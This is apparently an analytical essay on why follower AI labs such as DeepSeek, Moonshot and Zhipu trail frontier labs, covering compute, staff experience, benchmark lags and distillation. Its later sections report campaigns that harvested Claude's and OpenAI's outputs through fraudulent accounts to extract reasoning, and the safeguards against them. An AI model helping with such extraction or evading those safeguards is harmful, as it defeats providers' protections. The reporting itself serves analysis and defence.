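Ergo and Kimi beat the leaders on the public test but fell well behind them on the private tasks, where Ergo overtook Kimi. The gap was wider still on Amazon's longest tasks, where Ergo solved 20.5% and Opus 5.5 solved 60.1%. A company that looks nearly level on public tests may therefore still be well behind. The comparison between Ergo and Kimi is less reliable, because Amazon's engineers probably built Ergo with Amazon's kind of work in mind. The table understates what Meta can do, since Muse Spark Open is weaker than Muse Wonder.

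Reflection's result suggests that experienced founders don't guarantee a strong model. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in 2024, and its first model, Beam, came last of these eight.

Amazon had experienced people, although Ergo seems to fit the prediction that a rich newcomer will stumble. In June 2024 it had hired David Luan, a former vice-president of engineering at OpenAI, and several colleagues from his start-up, Adept. Amazon also needed a leading model of its own less than Meta did, because it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sold access to Claude through its cloud. Only the chips used by Amazon's own researchers would have helped Ergo, and outsiders do not know how many chips went to them rather than to customers.

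### Chinese companies with less compute

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have done far better than their computing power would suggest. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors in a leaked talk that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds that four-to-one ratio reasonable for running a finished model, but for training, one of Nvidia's newest chips does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

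Cunningham estimates that pretraining Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, around seven times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the figure for another Chinese model, LongCat 2.0. Kimi K3 came out 95 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure.

Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips and reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. If so, a company from outside the field avoided the kind of trouble that set Meta back weeks in 2021, and did so on less familiar hardware. Yet LongCat performs well below the leading models. Evidently a company can keep a large run stable without producing an excellent model, and knowledge of how to keep runs stable seems to have spread further than knowledge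 of how to make a model excellent.

The other three, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had more years of experience. Zhipu paid for the computing used to train GLM-130B in 2022, and its current models still use the GLM name. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research with Google. DeepSeek's staff are the best documented.

### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

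In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people behind five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and early 2025. They found institutional affiliations for 201 of the 223 listed contributors. Of those with known affiliations, 111 (55%) had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some connection with an American institution, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

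Zegart and Johnston stress how much China gains from researchers who train in America and go home. Their list of American institutions suggests that this training was mostly academic. The list is largely universities, with one entry for Google and none for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The Google entry is a current affiliation, so that person may have moved from DeepSeek to Google rather than the other way. A year at a university can teach someone a lot about research, but American universities were not training models of this size.

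The study's data come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, which can miss jobs that produced no papers. The American institutions in the data include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies, where a language-model engineer is unlikely to have worked, so OpenAlex may have confused some of DeepSeek's staff with other people of the same name. Such errors would also help explain why the study found so many people with foreign experience when Liang had said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas. The sample also includes people who did not train models. Of the V2 paper's 156 contributors, 31 labelled data and 18 worked in business and compliance.

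Apart from the missing jobs, most of these errors would exaggerate the staff's American experience. So the study is fairly strong evidence that a team can reach the level of o1 without many people who have worked at the leading American laboratories. It does not show that skill was unimportant, because DeepSeek's researchers had respectable publication records and 31 people worked on all five papers. A typical DeepSeek author was about as well established as a typical author on OpenAI's o1 report.

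DeepSeek's staff had plenty of chances to learn from their own work. The company described a 67-billion-parameter model in January 2024, V2 in May and V3 in December. By the usual rule, training them took about 0.8, 1.0 and 3.3 × 10^24 operations respectively. A stable team that trains three large models in a year can build up tacit skill through trial and error, without anyone to teach it.

### Whether copying can offset a tenfold gap in compute

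Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute probably cannot make up the difference by copying their methods, though it accepted that copying works. For example, after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only an outline of the design built a similar program within seven months. The copy scored 80 on a test where the original scored 90, and took perhaps half the compute.

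Its best evidence is that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If followers could simply take over the leaders' discoveries, they would have little need to experiment and could put most of their compute into the final run. Cunningham similarly thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's compute. In Cottier's cost model, that would make K at least 5, the value he gave to his least experienced team.

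Epoch AI adds that ideas and people move in both directions. American companies read DeepSeek's papers too, and can pay staff more. Epoch AI puts typical pay for a junior researcher at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even a follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep making progress during that time.

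Epoch AI reports that the leading laboratories also spend most of their compute on experiments, so a large share spent on experiments is not evidence that a company is bad at copying. MiniMax and Zhipu may be testing new ideas of their own, or they may be relearning by trial and error what the leaders already know, as one would expect if much of that knowledge were tacit. The spending totals do not separate these activities.

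A stronger reply comes from how short the lags are. Suppose that the cost of reaching a given level falls fourfold a year, as Amodei has said. A follower with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the compute would then be behind by:

log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months

Moonshot's recent models were two to three months behind the leaders, rather than 20. Copying the leaders' methods is an obvious possible explanation for the difference of about 17 months. Epoch AI allows about three months for a training run, so such a short lag would suggest that Moonshot learned what it needed almost at once.

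That calculation, however, overstates how well the followers have done. The tenfold gap is in total spending, and the gap between individual training runs may be smaller. Results on Amazon's private tasks suggest that public tests make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Followers may also have trained on the leaders' outputs, which Epoch AI considers the most promising way for them to save compute. Epoch AI was asking whether a follower can compete at the frontier, which is harder than staying a few months behind it. None of the Chinese companies has taken the lead, so Epoch AI's main conclusion stands, though copying seems to help more than it thought.

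### What so few cases can support

The regression by Mertens and colleagues replaces a handful of stories with hundreds of models. They find that differences between companies explain 14% to 18% of the variation in scores, after allowing for compute and release date. They also express each company's advantage as extra compute. In their model, ten times the compute raises a score by 0.79 on a logarithmic scale of the odds of a right answer. DeepSeek's models score 0.28 higher on that scale than those of small developers with the same compute, so its advantage is worth:

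10^(0.28 ÷ 0.79) = 2.3 times the compute

The same formula gives about 5 for Meta, 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. The regression cannot separate skill from private data and methods, so these figures are not reliable measures of skill. Few people in the field would rank DeepSeek's engineers last among these companies. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are also too imprecise to rule out that either company has no advantage.

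The developers' order also depends on which models are included. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, xAI comes first, followed by OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta comes last. This order would fit the idea that veterans make better use of compute, but it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's judgement that xAI's models were inefficient. Both the order and that judgement rest partly on guesses about how much compute the closed models used.

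Efficiency also varies within companies. Mertens and colleagues find that, after allowing for compute, date and developer, a model near the top of the range uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Some of this difference comes from tuning models for particular subjects. Even so, a company's skill does not reliably carry over from one model to the next, as Meta found with Llama 4.

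About ten companies are too few to estimate how much each of at least four possible causes (skill, secrets, compute and motive) contributed. The causes affect one another. Investors give money to famous researchers, who buy chips, which attract more researchers. The comparison also leaves out companies that gave up without releasing anything.

The cases still show that compute and practice together do not guarantee a good model, because Meta had both in 2025 and did not produce one. A company can also get within a few months of the frontier with hardly any former employees of the leading American laboratories, as DeepSeek did. No company in this group has reached the frontier itself without a great deal of compute, but every company with that much compute has also been able to hire almost anyone it wanted.

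## Measured gaps between open-weight and closed models

Ten or so companies are too few to show how long catching up usually takes, so several groups have compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private and sell access. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu usually release their weights, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, so this is roughly a comparison of followers with leaders. Most estimates of the lag from 2026 are between two and seven months.

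### From a score to a date

Raschka makes the simplest calculation, counting the days from when a public closed model first reaches a given index score to the release of an open-weight model that matches that score.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368.

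An open-weight model's lag behind closed models is shortest at release and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag over all days would be 64 + 45 = 109 days. Studies that average the lag over every day therefore give longer lags than studies that count only release days.

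Raschka's release-day figures for other models show no steady trend. They include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

The release date of the weights can also be misleading. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm whose index Raschka used, published scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 27 October, eight days before anyone could download it. Moonshot had presumably caught up with Fable 5.1 by then, within 56 days, so the delay in releasing the weights isn't evidence about its engineers' skill.

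### Old and new models on one scale

Most tests become too easy within a few years, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 have often taken no useful test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way round this, which is to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) works this way. The index that Raschka used, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, also relies on item response theory, the branch of statistics behind such estimates. In a common version:

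expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

The parameter s sets how sharply scores rise with ability. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, and one with an ability of 158 would score 83%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Two models that were never scored on the same test can then be compared through other models that were scored on both models' tests.

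Epoch AI applied its index to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of all had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it re-estimated the index many times from random resamples of the data. It treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's best estimate to be higher, it was six.

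The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. By that comparison, the gap looks much longer than four months, probably partly because the matching rule is lenient.

An earlier study by Epoch AI found an average gap of three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The rise to four months is smaller than the difference between the two matching rules, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind.

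Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need. Mozilla fitted trends to these data and found that the task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, with a lag of about 4.4 months. At the closed models' pace, that lag means they can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

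2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

When closed models manage 12-hour tasks, open ones would manage about seven hours. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction.

This estimate agrees less well with Epoch AI's four-month lag than it seems to. According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length when the index began. If that still held in 2026, an 8-point gap would mean that the leading models could complete tasks about three times as long. Two studies can therefore report nearly the same lag in months but imply different gaps in capability.

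### One model with five lags

The measured gap between Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the same look-back method as Raschka on an older Artificial Analysis index. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran its own evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute also ran its own for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cybersecurity.

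| Tester | Kind of test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Combined general index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 |

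Zhipu's know-how is the same in every row. AISI's short tests were 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. One of its long tests was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security knowledge for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI gave the long tests less weight because it had only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

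AISI concluded in July that open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3. The larger estimate does not necessarily mean that open models were improving more slowly. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in ability in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat them. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, so GLM-5.3 had apparently not matched that jump. Until an open model does, the gap grows by a day each day, even if open models are improving quickly, and then it shrinks by months at once.

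Lags also differ by subject. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's new index. On another of those tests, which covers scientific research tasks, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Three eras and a failed forecast

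In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the research firm SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to using a single scale. They argue that people design each test to separate the models of its day, and that developers then work on it until it no longer separates them. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they chose the tests that mattered at the time, such as school mathematics problems for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and ran most of them themselves.

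On this view, the gap moves in cycles, widening when one company makes an advance and narrowing as the others work out what it did. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

That result can be true while the average lag stays flat, because the first model of an era is an easier target than the current leader. Three eras also give only two halvings, and the researchers chose the tests partly by taste. Their objection is still reasonable. yaroslavvb, who used one set of hard modern tests throughout, warned that models from 2023 all score so low on them that their ranking is unreliable. Item response methods reduce that problem, but they still describe general ability with one number, even if developers in a new era are trying to improve different abilities.

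A forecast from June 2026 shows the risk of relying on one index. The lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to that lag, and the line reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not take this very seriously. He repeated the exercise on 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. It had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately on most other measures.

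Raschka's calculation for the projected date puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The gap on Artificial Analysis's old index had nonetheless been narrowing roughly as the trend line suggested. In mid-June GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind the closed leader, and by 1 September, according to Mozilla, the best open model was only 3 points behind. On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version containing harder and more private tests, and the gap on the new version was 12 points.

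### Tuning to the tests

Developers can raise a model's score on a public test without making it much more useful, by training on problems that resemble the test or keeping the version that scores best on it. Scores can also rise because developers failed to remove the test questions from the training text. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and thinks a plausible reason is that their makers tune more aggressively for public ones. It therefore thinks its four-month estimate of the gap is more likely to be too short than too long.

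The new Artificial Analysis index, 60% of which consists of private questions or held-out answers, points the same way. Among models whose weights were already available that day, the best scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36 and far below the leader's 58. But Artificial Analysis changed the subjects and difficulty of the tests at the same time, and points on the old and new indexes are not the same size, so nobody can say how much of the change from 3 points to 12 was due to tuning. The followers were also further behind on Amazon's private tasks, which raises the same suspicion.

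A small amount of tuning can change the measured lag by months. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models gained about one ECI point a month. At that pace, an open-weight model that gained 2 points from tuning alone would look two months closer to the frontier than it was. Closed models get some tuning too, so the error depends on the difference between the two groups' gains from tuning.

### Models that nobody outside can test

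All of these studies date a closed model from its public appearance. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One example is the research version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sources are anonymous and don't quantify the gap, but there is no doubt that stronger private models exist.

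The leader's real head start is:

real lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, and Moonshot had finished Kimi K3.1 Pro one month before publishing the weights, the lag between the finished models would be about four months, rather than the two months between their releases. These delays are hypothetical, and outsiders rarely know the true ones.

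Mills also reports a debate inside both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If they did, open-weight models would catch up with the last public closed models and the measured lag would fall to zero, even if open-weight developers had learned nothing new about how the leading companies work.

Followers' business decisions can also change the lag. Epoch AI observed in April that Alibaba seemed to be turning towards closed releases, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. If the strongest open developer stops publishing weights, the lag grows even though its engineers are as good as before.

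Open-weight releases usually don't explain how to make the model. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other open-weight developers have undisclosed knowledge too. A four-month lag is therefore the time one well-equipped company needs to match another, and the methods may take much longer to reach everyone else. DeepSeek matched o1 on many tests within about four months, but the first fully open model built for reasoning came 14 months after o1-preview.

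### What a steady lag implies

If compute is what holds followers back, a steady lag is what one would expect from a steady ratio between the followers' compute and the leaders'. Epoch AI reads the record this way, though only as a weak guess. The relation is:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute means the number of operations multiplied by the gains from better methods. If both companies increase their compute fourfold a year and methods also improve fourfold, effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be ten months behind. The earlier estimate for a tenfold gap was 20 months because it left out growth in the follower's budget. Ten months is still longer than most of the measured lags. Compute alone would produce a four-month lag only if the leader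 had about 2.5 times as much as the follower for comparable work.

Epoch AI's average estimate of the gap rose only from three months to four, whereas Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that the gaps would widen greatly once laboratories stopped publishing. The argument that undisclosed methods give laboratories a large lead therefore looks weaker, at least in his version. Either the methods get out, other developers quickly find equivalents, or the methods matter less than he thought. He could still be right if the gap has widened among models that outsiders cannot test.

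Sernau's view that leading laboratories have no lasting barrier against competitors implies that lags should keep shrinking. The SemiAnalysis figures and the falling cybersecurity lag that AISI measured up to July are consistent with this, but Dborin's flat average lag is not.

The length of the lag tells us more about tacit skill than its steadiness does. Epoch AI assumes a training run takes about three months, so a company that is two to four months behind has almost no time to see a rival's model and then learn how to build one. Its engineers must already have most of the necessary skill, or be working on the same ideas at the same time. A new technique that took practice to master should lengthen the lag for a while. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, which would fit that pattern, but a secret that took time to rediscover would have the same effect.

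These averages cannot show how a less experienced team would do. Every study uses the best open-weight model available, whoever made it, so companies that fall behind drop out of the calculation. The lag could also stay short because followers train on the leaders' outputs, which they can start collecting the day a new model goes on sale.

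## Training on a rival's outputs as a way round missing know-how

A company that trains its model on a rival's answers, a method called distillation, can acquire a capability without learning how the rival produced it. This makes short lags harder to interpret, because a follower that used distillation could get the same test scores as one that worked out the training method. A follower that matches a new reasoning model within four months may have worked out the method, or it may have collected several hundred thousand of that model's solutions and trained its own model to imitate them.

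### How one model learns from another

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, the student learns from both numbers. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a rival can't do this with a closed model, because the company selling access doesn't reveal these probabilities. The rival gets only the words the teacher picked, and trains the student to predict them one token at a time, as in pretraining.

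DeepSeek tried this kind of training with its own reasoning model, R1. It took the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1's later training and fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them, with no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists the scores of four of these fine-tuned models alongside R1's.

| Model | Parameters in use (billions) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
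| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Imitation passed on a way of working through mathematics much better than it passed on scientific knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME, where o1-preview had scored 44.6%, but was 24 points behind it on GPQA, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. The smallest student solved most of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, but did only a little better than guessing on GPQA.

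It was also cheap. Epoch AI puts the text needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. For the largest student, one pass over that much text takes:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about a 400th of GPT-3's training compute, not counting the compute used to pretrain the Qwen model and generate the answers. For a model of that size, training on R1's answers also gave a much higher AIME score than DeepSeek got from reinforcement learning alone. A team that used this method would not need to know about reward rules or clipping limits, which the Tsinghua and ByteDance researchers had to work out for themselves.

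### The allegations of 2026

DeepSeek was free to distil its own model, as companies routinely do to make smaller versions of their products. The dispute is over training on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this around the time of R1's release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

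| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
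| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| SenseTime | – | – | – |

The September totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. Also, not every exchange became training text. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some customers' requests with Claude while the customers thought they were using the companies' own models. If so, anyone who judged Kimi or DeepSeek by those answers was judging Claude. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

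In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies name six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and say the activity has been going on since at least late 2024.

The agencies' main argument for calling it the core is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek used "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1 and could only have contributed to later versions. Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, after the period the agencies give. Moonshot's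 list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

DeepSeek had answered the older accusation about R1 in 2025, when it told reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages used to pretrain the base model contained some AI-written text. The denial is more plausible because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any worked examples, and other teams later got large gains from reinforcement learning on an ordinary base model. But DeepSeek's reply covered only R1, not the campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026.

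Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that shares Anthropic's concern, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that they are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in February it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips. OpenAI has since reported a similar effort, which began in early July, to extract its models' reasoning (*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, 30 September 2026). A second company's report makes it more likely that large-scale harvesting took place, but not that harvesting explains the followers' progress.

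### How much it helps

The gap between American and Chinese models hasn't closely followed the reported harvesting. SCSP, reading approximate values from a chart of Epoch AI's index, puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Kimi K3 gives a gap of 5 points. Much of the narrowing came before most of the activity the agencies describe, and the gap then widened while the alleged campaigns continued. This is weak evidence, because developers may have trained on GPT-4's outputs in 2023 without anyone tracking it, and chips and methods changed over the same period.

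Lambert, who worked on the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, tried to judge the effect from the amount of text. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team had used 20 billion tokens of this kind of material and could reasonably have used ten times as much, so he thought the two companies had enough text to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He still doubted that it was a crucial factor.

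Lambert based his view of DeepSeek on the February figure, but the September count of 12.1 million exchanges is about 80 times higher. If those exchanges are as long as he assumed, they contain 120 to 300 billion tokens. Even if DeepSeek could use only a tenth of those tokens, it would have about as many as went into Olmo 3.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. It estimates that the Qwen students matched the MATH scores of models that would have needed perhaps hundreds of times more pretraining compute, but the saving was only several times when measured by GPQA. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed to that. Another clue comes from OpenAI's small "mini" models. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time,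 although the smaller model does worse on tests of factual recall. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed across a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but not by a factor of ten.

A saving of that size would matter a great deal for the lags. If effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about ten months behind. Suppose that distillation makes its compute go four times as far:

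log(10 ÷ 4) ÷ log 16 = 0.33 years, or about 4 months

Four months is close to the lag that most studies of open-weight models have measured. Distillation could therefore account for the whole difference between the expected lag and the measured one, but so could better engineering or copied methods. The calculation also leaves out distillation by the leaders, which would keep the gap the same if both sides gained equally. Lambert, for example, attributes much of the success of one generation of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model to distillation from the larger Opus.

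Anthropic's experiments show that the kind of text matters as well as the amount. A Chinese news report, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, failing about 44% more tasks. The second model still did well, but without the student's score before distillation, nobody can tell how much of either result came from Claude.

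### Skills that a rival's answers cannot supply

Pretraining is the clearest limit on what a rival's outputs can replace. DeepSeek could teach Qwen models with R1's outputs because Alibaba had already trained those models on trillions of tokens. Even at 25,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would come to 575 billion tokens, under 2% of the 35 trillion that Cunningham assumed for Kimi K3. Moonshot had to find the rest of its text elsewhere and keep the training run stable. Claude's answers to programming questions would not have taught its engineers which jumps in the loss to ignore, or prevented faulty cables in their cluster.

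Large-scale reinforcement learning also limits what a developer can gain from a rival's outputs, because methods such as GRPO train a model on answers it generates itself. A teacher's solution shows the student what good work looks like, but not which of the student's own habits lead to mistakes. Lambert says that generating answers takes most of the compute in this kind of training and that another model's answers cannot replace the model's own. He therefore expected distillation to become less important. He also thinks the Chinese companies' published research shows that they have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, which they must have built and learned to run.

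Distillation takes skill. According to Lambert's Interconnects post, researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make a student model worse, and he calls the problem "fundamentally a research problem". A company has to choose the questions, throw out bad answers and decide how much of the material to mix into its training data. Some of the know-how needed to do this well may be as hard to write down as the know-how it replaces.

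The work that a rival's outputs can replace comes mostly between pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning. The outputs supply worked examples that a company would otherwise have to get from human experts or its own long experiments. They can also supply judgements of quality, and good judgements make it practical to train on work that no simple rule can mark. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and that Zhipu used Claude to filter training data, set tasks and write the tests for them.

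In some of Anthropic's cases, Claude also did engineering work. Alibaba used it to help develop its training infrastructure and its practice environments for reinforcement learning. SenseTime had it write the distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. This work relied on the same access as distillation but was separate from it, since nobody was training on the answers. It might make up for missing experience in the areas where copied text is no help. Anthropic does not say how well Claude did these jobs or how much the companies' own engineers had to correct.

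So a short lag is still fairly good evidence that a company can pretrain a large model and run reinforcement learning on it. It is much weaker evidence that the company could have produced the worked examples, or found the methods that produced them, without a stronger model to learn from. The older cases don't have this problem, because Meta, BigScience and Tsinghua pretrained their GPT-3-class models on ordinary text, and their delays had nothing to do with access to a stronger model.

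Followers may also be able to start learning from a rival's outputs much sooner than from its secret methods. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Working out how Anthropic had improved the model would surely have taken longer. The report shows how quickly MiniMax began collecting the new model's outputs, but not how soon its own model improved.

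### The cut in harvested data

If distillation has been hiding a lack of know-how, removing it should expose the lack. Something like this may now be happening. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), that figure covers tokens of extracted reasoning but not ordinary answers, which distillers may still be able to collect. 许 adds that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid use, which suggests that it took the problem seriously and was not only making a political argument.

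OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November. According to the summary in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), attempts to extract protected reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Two of the main teachers therefore became harder to copy within a few months of each other.

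The followers' models of late 2026 are too early to show the safeguards' effect. Moonshot finished Kimi K3.1 Pro by late October, so it had almost certainly gathered most of the model's training text before the safeguards could make much difference. If a training run takes about three months, the first models made mainly under the new conditions would appear in early 2027. Even then, companies could keep using the answers they had already collected, which would become less useful only as newer models learned to do things those answers don't demonstrate.

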